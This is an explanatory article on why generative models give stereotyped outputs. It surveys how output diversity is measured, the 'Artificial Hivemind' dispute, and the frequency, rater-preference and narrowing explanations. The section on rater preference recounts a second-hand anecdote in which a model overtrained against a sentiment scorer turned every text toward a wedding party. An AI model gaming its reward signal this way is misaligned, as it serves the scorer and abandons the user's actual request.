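# Why generative models give stereotyped outputs: training-data frequency, human ratings and loss of diversity in fine-tuning

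## What are stereotyped outputs, and what could cause them?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or images on request. When they get the same request many times, their outputs are rarely identical, but they often share a subject, a few names or a visual style that the user didn't ask for. Researchers usually call this mode collapse, a term first used for an older family of image generators, and they disagree about its causes.

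For example, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) tested the request "write a story" on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model received five near-identical wordings of the request 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories in total. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, compared with 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum. The comparison is loose, because the Reddit writers were answering specific prompts while the models could write about anything, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 500 to 1.

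A stereotyped output is one whose genre, characters, wording or look recurs far more often than the prompt requires. If a user asks for a lighthouse story, a lighthouse in every answer is not a stereotype, because the prompt requires it. A stereotyped story isn't necessarily bad. The note *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that the loss of variety shows only across many outputs, so a casual user who sees one polished answer has no reason to suspect it.

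To study stereotyped outputs, we need to look at the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible responses to a prompt. There are far too many possible stories to list the probability of each, so researchers estimate the distribution by sending the same prompt many times and counting the results. If 500 of 1,000 stories have a lighthouse, the model gives lighthouse stories a total probability of about one half. Mode collapse means that the distribution is concentrated on a few responses although many others would be acceptable.

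### Repetition, resemblance and default genre

People who complain that "AI writing is all the same" may mean any of several things, and they need different explanations.

One form is repetition within a single model. Of the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected from Claude Haiku 4.5, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated stories in four languages with 20 models. With no countermeasure in place, two characters drawn at random from the same batch shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

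Different models can also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, using a numerical measure of closeness in meaning, and found average similarities of 71% to 82% between pairs of models. But a model can repeat itself without resembling others. In the lighthouse experiment, the lighthouse was common to all four models, but "Elias" was overwhelmingly a Gemini name, while GPT-5.4-Mini favoured "Mara" and the Allen Institute's OLMo model favoured "Elara".

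Another kind of stereotyped output is the default genre, which is what a model writes when the prompt leaves the choice open. It can differ from what people write or want. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of users' fiction prompts as fan fiction and over a quarter as sexually explicit, whereas models' default stories feature clockmakers and lighthouse keepers. But sameness alone does not prove a departure from human habits. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People might well make the same comparison, but neither Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues collected human answers, so it is unknown whether models differ from people on this example.

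The distinction matters because these patterns can have different causes. Almost any process that narrows the output distribution will make a model repeat itself. For different models to produce similar outputs, they need something in common, whether the same web text, raters with the same tastes, or training examples copied from one another's output. If the models' default genre is unlike human writing, an explanation must also show why they favor that genre in particular, such as why they write about lighthouses rather than spaceships or divorce courts.

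### How developers make a text model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives as a web page or a book might.

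Much of the research on stereotyped outputs uses the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes their training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. A modern base model is therefore an imperfect guide to what is on the web.

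Everything after the base model is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to predict those responses, which teaches it to answer. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a tuned model given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" replies with full sentences about George W. Bush instead of just filling in the name. People once wrote most of the example responses, but other models now write many of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one branch of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers that came from just two models.

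The next stage is training on preference data, which consists of pairs or sets of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would choose. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its score. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The rater can also be a model. For Olmo 3, a GPT model judged some of the pairs.

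Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs and sets the reward accordingly. In its pure form, this reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

These recipes have changed quickly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces them from OpenAI's three steps of 2022 to the 2024 sequence of SFT, DPO and training on checkable answers. In the 2026 pattern it describes, developers train a set of specialist models and then train one general model to match their token probabilities. So "RLHF" in older discussions can refer to quite different kinds of training.

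### Temperature and top-p

Once a model has computed its probabilities, software uses them to pick a token. One setting that affects the pick is temperature, written T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so the likelier token is picked almost 99% of the time. At T = 2, the odds fall to 3:1.

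With top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In the same example, a top-p of 0.9 removes the less likely token altogether.

Both settings can make a model look narrower than it is, so comparisons between models are fair only at matched values. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, even for the base model, whose recommended temperature is 1.0. Jiang and colleagues used 1.0 and 0.9, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

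A temperature that is effectively too low probably doesn't explain the whole problem. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus raised the temperature on a model that gave near-identical answers to the question "Are bugs real?". The answers hardly changed at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9. This is because a token with a 99% probability against a single rival at a temperature of 1 still has about 96% at 1.4, while a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rivals, most of them nonsense in context. Raising the temperature makes the nonsense more likely along with the sensible alternatives. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) also found that changing the temperature did little for the variety of stories.

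### Three explanations and what each predicts

Models may write about lighthouses because lighthouses are common in their training text. This is the frequency hypothesis. It needs no other mechanism, because pretraining teaches models to imitate text. It predicts that the base model already shows the pattern, in proportion to its training text. If one in a hundred stories in that text has a lighthouse, about one in a hundred of the base model's stories should have one. This prediction can be hard to test. Thennal and Hatzel left the base model out of their Olmo comparison because it did not produce coherent stories and kept missing the word limit.

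The rater-preference hypothesis is that stereotyped outputs come from the preferences of the people or reward models that judge responses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, in their review of proposed causes, give a prominent place to typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good responses, or more exactly the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability. If the hypothesis is right, human raters who compare two responses of equal quality, only one of which has the pattern, should choose that one more than half the time.

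*Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote about a reward that led a model to repeat one theme. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, recalled that OpenAI researchers had once overtrained a model to score well with a program that rated positive sentiment. Whatever opening the model received, its text ended up describing a wedding party. In one case it broke off the story it was telling and started an unrelated one with a wedding in it. The anecdote is second-hand, and because the scorer was a program, it doesn't show whether human raters prefer stories with lighthouses.

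According to the narrowing hypothesis, fine-tuning concentrates a model's outputs on whichever responses happen to be favoured, almost regardless of their content. There is good reason to expect this from preference training, because the reward model scores one response at a time and so gives no reward for variety. If one story scores slightly higher than the rest, writing that story every time earns the most reward. Developers want this for factual questions, since a user who asks for the boiling point of water wants the answer, not a sample of what people have written about it. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall at an identifiable stage of training, whatever the subject.

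Random numbers are the clearest example because they have no genre. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces failures at random sampling to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Sample What You Say* (2026), summarising work from the same year, adds that models collapse further onto one answer at every post-training stage, though they can describe the correct distribution when asked. It is hard to attribute this collapse to the training text or to anyone's literary taste.

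More than one explanation can be true. The training text might make the lighthouse one of several hundred plausible settings, raters might slightly prefer it, and narrowing might then turn that small lead into half of all stories. Each prediction would then be partly true, and the question would be how much each cause contributes. Narrowing without a shared preference should lead different models to different outputs, which is roughly what happened with the names Elias, Mara and Elara. But narrowing alone does not explain why all four models used the lighthouse, unless they learned from one another's output or from the same examples.

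### The post that blamed RLHF

Much of the early discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus published in 2022 under a longer title ending "due to RLHF". The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Small changes to the prompt seldom changed the tuned model's top choice. Its ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to davinci's, which counts against the idea that tuning had merely exaggerated a bias in the base model.

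But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Its 2022 announcement described RLHF at length and mentioned only in a footnote that the models on sale were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. In November 2022 janus changed the post's title, added a correction at the top and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A commenter there cited OpenAI's documentation, which gave the actual method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

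That did not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. When asked which models had produced the samples, Jan Leike of OpenAI said they were a mix of previously trained models, probably including very few base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits from the samples, but outsiders had no way to check.

A follow-up in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. The post argued that the KL penalty in RLHF might even protect variety, since plain fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. It also acknowledged that the base model in the comparison should have been code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. Later that year, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta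 and colleagues, 2023) made a more controlled comparison and found that RLHF gave substantially less varied responses to a given prompt than SFT did.

Readers of the March post also objected to its measure, which was how evenly the model spread its probability over the next token. One commenter, who found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous at poetry than its predecessor, thought it measured the wrong thing. A model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

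## How is sameness measured, and compared with what?

Repeated sampling accurately represents a model's output distribution only if the conditions stay the same. Researchers therefore fix the temperature and other settings, and send the prompt in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. They often add a few paraphrases, because a pattern that appears with only one wording may be caused by that wording. Then they either sort the responses into categories, such as genres, or use software to estimate how similar the responses are.

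The exact wording can make a difference. Jiang and colleagues, whose *Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known work in this area, print one of their prompts as "Write a metaphor about time". Schaeffer and colleagues checked the data and found that the models had really received "Write a metaphor involving time". They tried both versions on 13 models, and the second produced slightly more variety across the models as a group. (Their main experiment had used 15 models, but the providers had withdrawn two of them in the meantime.)

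Researchers also have to discard incoherent responses, which look diverse because one string of nonsense rarely resembles another. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found that two very small models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque. When they read the responses, they saw that the models could not write coherently in those languages.

### How many responses are enough?

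A genre's share of a sample is an estimate of its share of the model's output distribution. If a genre makes up a share p of n independent responses, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a genre that makes up half of 1,000 stories, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 47% and 53%. For half of 50 stories, it is about 14 points.

The formula fails for a genre that never appears in the sample, but that genre's true share is probably under about 3/n, where n is the number of stories. For example, if a model writes a detective story 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 stories is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. So if 1,000 stories include no detective story, the true share is probably under 0.3%. For 50 stories the limit is 6%, so 50 responses are enough to find a dominant genre but not to show that a model has lost its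 rarer ones.

These margins cover only the random variation from sampling responses. A thousand responses to one prompt provide a lot of information about that prompt but very little about any other. For claims about open-ended requests in general, the number of prompts therefore usually matters more than the number of responses to each. This is why Davey and colleagues treat each prompt as a single observation in their significance tests, even though they drew 50 responses to it from every model.

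### Counting kinds of response

Suppose 70% of a model's stories are fantasy, and mystery, romance and science fiction make up 10% each. The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage in the most common genre, which is 70% here. It's easy to understand, but it ignores how the other stories are distributed. It would still be 70% whether they belonged to one genre or thirty.

The effective number takes all the shares into account. It is the number of equally common genres that would be as diverse as the observed mix. One way to calculate it starts from Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw is. To get the entropy, we multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and drop the minus sign. For shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the entropy is 0.94, and raising e to that power gives an effective number of about 2.6.

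The other common version uses collisions, meaning cases where two randomly chosen stories have the same genre. The chance of a collision here is 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.52, so the effective number is 1/0.52, about 1.9. Both versions are valid, but the entropy version gives more weight to rare genres, so an effective number means little unless we know which formula produced it. The collision version gives the number of equally common options that would produce the same chance of a match. For example, Mozo Quesada and colleagues reported a 7.3% chance that two characters share a first name, which is what we would expect from about 14 equally common names.

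Both versions also depend on what counts as a kind, and this can matter more than the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read their 750 metaphors about time and record what each response compared time to. The labels seem reliable, since a second, independent reading of 100 responses agreed every time on whether a river was present. By the entropy formula, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. But 132 of the responses listed several metaphors instead of giving one, which only five of the 15 models did regularly. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. The first figure may suit someone who wants to know how many ideas a user will see, but the second is better for learning which idea a model picks.

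Measured variety also depends on whose responses are pooled. If one model always names its hero Elias, another Mara and a third Elara, each model has an effective number of one, but the pool of all their stories has an effective number of three. Because a pooled figure can hide complete repetition within each model, researchers need to report variety within models and differences between models separately.

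### Measuring similarity without labels

Labelling responses takes work, and many don't fit into clear categories. The usual alternative is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of responses is the mean pairwise similarity. This score has no natural unit, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the content is the same, and different embedding models give different scores to the same texts.

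An average also discards the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a set of mild rephrasings of one idea can have the same mean similarity as a set with one dominant idea and a few very different ones. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested this measure and 20 others more systematically in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). For each component, they built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which that component increased in five steps, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They did the same with artificial data.

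Mean pairwise distance, the reverse of mean similarity, did worse than several alternatives on all three components, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They ranked graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, best overall, followed by the Vendi score. These results are a good reason to doubt small differences in mean similarity. They are a weaker reason to dismiss large ones, because the measure did much better with some embedding models than with others, and sorting Wikipedia sentences by topic is quite different from comparing answers to one prompt.

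The Vendi score is an effective number that needs no labels. *The Vendi Score* (2022) calculates it from an n-by-n table of the similarities between n texts, where each text's similarity to itself is 1. Every entry is divided by n, so the table's eigenvalues add up to one. They measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The entropy formula then turns them into an effective number, as if they were genre shares. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a collection with a score of v is as diverse as "v completely dissimilar samples".

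For the four genres above, the Vendi score and the entropy version are both 2.6 if stories in the same genre are identical and stories in different genres have a similarity of zero. If stories in different genres instead have a similarity of 0.7, which is realistic for answers to the same prompt, the Vendi score falls to about 1.7, although the genres are just as common as before. It falls because the genres aren't very different, which the researcher may or may not want the score to reflect.

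The measured diversity of a real collection can vary just as widely with the method. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an effective number of 12.0 for a set of 73 websites, using a version of the Vendi score based on collisions. Sorting the designs into six types, with each leftover site as its own type, gives 8.0 by entropy and 6.0 by collisions. The paper also warns against the common practice of estimating the margin of error by redrawing the sample many times with replacement, because the redrawn samples contain duplicates and so look less diverse than the original.

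Other measures are based only on wording. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of sequences. The score falls if a model begins every story with the same sentence but stays high if it tells the same story in new words, so it can miss the sameness that readers complain about. It also falls as the pool grows, because common phrases start to repeat. Davey and colleagues avoided it because they had 50 responses from each model but only about three from people, so the models would have looked repetitive whatever they wrote.

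Finally, a contradiction score uses a classifier to label whether one text contradicts another, implies it or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it. The score works reasonably well for answers that make claims, such as opinions or explanations. It is harder to justify for fiction, where two nearly identical lighthouse stories could count as diverse because the keeper drowns in one and survives in the other.

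### The evidence for an "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues relied mainly on mean pairwise similarity. From logs of real chatbot conversations, they collected about 26,000 requests that have many acceptable answers, and selected 100 that people had checked. Each model answered every selected request 50 times. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity of the 50 responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models was not much lower, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82.

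Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from one developer may well share training data, so this is weaker evidence than a match between companies. But DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases.

The paper's most famous illustration was a plot of the time metaphors. Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that the responses "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this was wrong, because three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings all found more than two groups. The plot had reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, which kept only 25% to 41% of the variation when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated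 the exercise with newer models. When the metaphors were labelled, a river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in only 13.6%, with some responses listing several metaphors. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as glaciers, trains and candles.

This correction to the description is fair, but it doesn't make the models look much more varied. The tail comes largely from the models that answer with lists. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses shared by the original team, the river cluster accounted for 90.2%, an even larger share than in the newer models, and the weaving cluster for only 3.3%.

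A better objection to the example is that time is an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, and the most common idea accounted for about 68% of the metaphors about time, compared with 23% of those about nature. Even for time, the average dissimilarity between two responses was 0.144 within a model and 0.301 in the pool of all models. The pooled figure is the exact sum of a within-model part and a between-model part, so differences between models account for slightly more than half of it. Part of that must come from some models answering with lists while others don't.

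### How similar should two answers be?

The other main criticism concerns what counts as high similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those for pairs of responses to different prompts, which were 0.1 to 0.2, so 0.8 looked enormous. But such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained more oxygen. Two answers to the same question will be far more similar than that no matter who wrote them, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

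Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder comparison, using pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. They found such pairs with a clustering algorithm on 50 prompts and with labels from Claude Fable 5 on 15. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% of them (using the labels) or 32% (using the clusters) were above 0.8. So a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two responses express the same idea. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

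Part of the original finding remains. In the shared-prompt data of Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. That run used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the rate under ordinary settings was at least as high. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity within models of 0.805 in their own newer set, in line with the original result. Models do concentrate on a few ideas, but the comparison can't show whether they do so more than people, because all the responses came from models.

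Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This problem is likely to get worse, which makes human writing from before chatbots more valuable as a baseline.

Jiang and colleagues have since reworded their paper. The plot's caption now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still mentions two "visual clusters". The paper now describes the comparison with random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline". The researchers softened their conclusion about remedies but still maintain that models repeat themselves and each other.

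### Comparing models with people

A matched baseline is a set of responses that shows how much similarity is normal. A test of whether models are less varied than people should use human answers to the same prompts as its baseline. Davey and colleagues found such answers in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most of which had at least three human answers, and drew 50 responses to each from 23 models whose weights are public.

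They used the same embedding model as Jiang et al. and Schaeffer et al., so we can compare the results. But only large gaps between the studies are worth much attention, because the prompts were different.

| Pair of responses | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, all from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
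| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.750 also appears when people are compared, which supports the complaint that random pairs are a poor baseline. But two models were still more alike than two people, by 0.093 on average. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that produced incoherent text in some languages.

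The larger gap, between 0.857 for one model and 0.657 for people, doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, because it sets one model, sampled repeatedly, against several different people. One person asked the same question 50 times might be repetitive too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. That makes sense for judging the effect on readers, but comparing different models with different people is the right way to decide whether models are less varied than human writers.

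Length is also a problem. The models' responses averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and longer answers may overlap more simply because they cover more of the obvious points. Davey and colleagues cut every response to its first 500 characters and found almost the same gap between one model and different people, both in shared character sequences and with a second embedding model. This helps, but it compares the openings of the models' answers with human answers that are often complete. They also did not repeat the check for different models against different people, the comparison we most need. The study also had only about three human answers per prompt, though the large number of prompts partly makes up for this.

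Different models were more alike than people were in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people were more alike than the models. Models tended to be less varied in the languages they translated into best, so poor command of Basque might explain the exception.

Similarly, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett gave models and people standard tests of creativity and found that the models' answers were substantially more similar to one another than people's were, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. Models therefore seem likely to give less varied answers than people to open-ended requests, but the size of the difference is uncertain. An average over hundreds of prompts also can't show whether this is true in a particular case, such as the river metaphor.

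### Similar meaning, different form

Most of these results depend on embeddings, which were designed mainly to match texts by topic. To find out what embeddings miss, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form (how the response is written and laid out). Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning but only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Embedding each sentence separately and finding its closest match in the other response gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, 0.606.

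Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, using 25 measures that ranged from embeddings to vocabulary, grammar, bullet points and stock closing phrases. For each measure, they calculated the average distance D between two responses from the same model, from different models, and from a random pair across all prompts. They combined the three into one score:

N = (D random − D between models) / (D random − D within a model)

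N is 1 if asking a second model gives no more variety than asking the first model again, and 0 if two models answering the same prompt differ as much as a random pair of responses. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between different models and 0.101 between responses from the same model, so N was about 0.91, the highest of all 25 measures. N was 0.34 for BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and about 0.1 for opening and closing phrases. So the models made similar points in different words, and each had its own way of starting and finishing a response.

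N shares some of the earlier comparison's weakness because its scale also includes random pairs. The embedding distance between two responses from different models was 74% greater than between two from the same model. N is close to 1 only because random pairs are much further apart than either. Qiu and colleagues accept that N is better for ranking the measures than as an absolute figure, and they base their analysis of changes over time on the distances themselves.

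That analysis used one model a year from each of five families between 2024 and 2026. Individual models became more repetitive, with the distance between a model's own responses falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But different models mostly became less alike, with the distance between them rising on 14 of 21 measures. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about meaning. Between models, the embedding distance fell by 10%, while the distance by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Since people's ratings agree better with sentence matching, the claim that models are converging on the same ideas looks less secure than the claim that each model repeats itself.

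The models were mostly small ones with public weights, and their sizes varied from year to year, so the trends may not hold for the largest commercial systems. The comparison also lacked human responses to the same prompts. But the general pattern agrees with the lighthouse experiment, where counting settings makes the four models look alike and counting names makes them look different.

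## Do models favour a genre because it is common in their training text?

The frequency hypothesis follows almost directly from how pretraining works. For each token, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a context leads to a fable half the time and to some other story half the time. A model that gives each option 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives fables 90%, the average loss rises to 1.20, because in half the cases it gave only 10% to what came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text.

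This supports the hypothesis but also limits it. Pretraining penalises a model for overestimating how common a genre is, so it doesn't explain why a genre that makes up 5% of the text would make up half of the output.

### Which frequency counts?

The loss depends on what follows a particular context, which can be very different from a genre's share of the whole web. Suppose a training corpus contains 100,000 stories, and 500 of them come after a request such as "write a story". These numbers are invented:

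| Genre | All 100,000 stories | The 500 that follow a request |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 40% | 10% |
| Crime | 30% | 10% |
| Gentle fable | 1% | 50% |
| Everything else | 29% | 30% |

A model that imitated this corpus perfectly would write a fable half the time when asked for a story, even though the corpus contains 40 romances for every fable. Real training text could well be similar, because bare requests for "a story" probably appear mostly in school worksheets, writing exercises and pasted chatbot conversations, and few romance writers put such a request above their work. Counting across the whole corpus, for example how often "lighthouse" occurs, is therefore not enough to answer the question.

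The relevant training text is hard to identify. The exact prompt may never have appeared in the training data, so the model's output depends on similar contexts, and there is no agreed way to decide which ones those are. A defender of the hypothesis can always suggest that the genre is common in contexts no one has counted. The most useful tests avoid this problem by comparing outputs with human text for one well-defined task, or by comparing a base model with the assistant developers made from it.

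### Why the output can differ from the text

Before training on web text, developers remove duplicate pages, filter out text that looks poor and repeat sources they value. If 10,000 websites have copied the same poem, it may appear in the training data 10,000 times or once, depending on how well the software recognises the copies. Outsiders can check this only for open corpora, and only by searching them. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a corpus of three trillion tokens used for the Allen Institute's earlier models, says that nobody could inspect all of it by hand.

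Sampling at a low temperature also makes common outputs even more common, but the size of the effect is hard to predict for stories because their genre is determined over many tokens.

Finally, a model learns from limited text, in which some contexts are rare. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) worked out mathematically whether this makes a model too repetitive or too varied, then tested their answer on artificial languages whose true diversity they knew.

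### Models trained on artificial languages

Their measure is the collision ratio, R. It is the chance that two independent outputs from the model match, divided by the same chance for the target, meaning the text or people that the model is supposed to imitate. If R is 1, the model is exactly as varied as its target. If R is 2, it has half the effective number of options. Skobelev and colleagues showed that the average ratio over many training runs is

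average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C

where C is the target's own chance of a match.

Variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to another, and it can only raise the ratio. Suppose two genres are equally common, so C is 0.5, and one run produces a 70:30 split while another produces 30:70. The errors cancel out on average, but each model has a 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 chance of a match, so R is 1.16. Random errors therefore make models more repetitive even if the errors don't favour either genre overall.

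Squared bias measures the error that remains after averaging over runs, and it also can only raise the ratio. Alignment is positive if the model tends to overrate options that are already common and negative if it underrates them. For example, suppose the training text has the earlier mix of 70% fantasy and 10% each of three other genres, and a model that has learned nothing gives each genre 25%. Squared bias adds 0.27 and alignment subtracts 0.54, so the chance of a match falls from 0.52 to 0.25. R is then about 0.48, which means the model is too varied.

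To test the formula, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which the probabilities for each token depended on the 16 tokens before it. For each language they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 amounts of data. In the first language, the models started from random settings. Those with the least data were too varied, but most of the others were too repetitive. In the second, the models started with a strong lean towards a few common tokens. Alignment then added to the repetition at intermediate amounts of data, but never accounted for more than 31% of the excess. So imperfect imitation can make a model somewhat repetitive even without raters.

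The problem should shrink as the model gets better at predicting its target. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap between the two chances of a match is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the model's loss above the lowest possible loss. This guarantee is weak for long texts because the excess loss adds up over tokens. An average excess of only 0.002 per token comes to 1 over a 500-token story, which makes the limit 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that.

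The experiments with human data are more informative. Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models were too repetitive at first, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. When the team fine-tuned all four on real answers, one model that had started close to the human level initially moved away from it, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. But after about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models were initially more varied than human programmers and two were less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

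These results support the premise of the frequency hypothesis, because models trained on varied human answers gave varied answers. They also show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model's outputs less varied. But choosing a survey option is much simpler than writing a story, and the experiments didn't include preference training, which could reduce variety no matter how much data the model had.

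### The rhyming default

Poetry is a good test of the hypothesis because rhyme is easy to count and scholars have large collections of human verse. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared about 5,700 poems from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 3,700 human poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Quatrains (four-line stanzas) made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but only 17% of the human ones. Roughly 65% of the models' lines rhymed, compared with 29% of the human lines.

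The models often wrote in this style even when the prompt called for something else. GPT-4 answered one request for a limerick, which normally has five lines, with five rhymed quatrains. The comparison with human poems isn't exact, because the models wrote equal numbers of poems in each form while sonnets made up over a fifth of the human sample. The websites also favour prestigious poems. Still, the choice of sample is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in quatrains.

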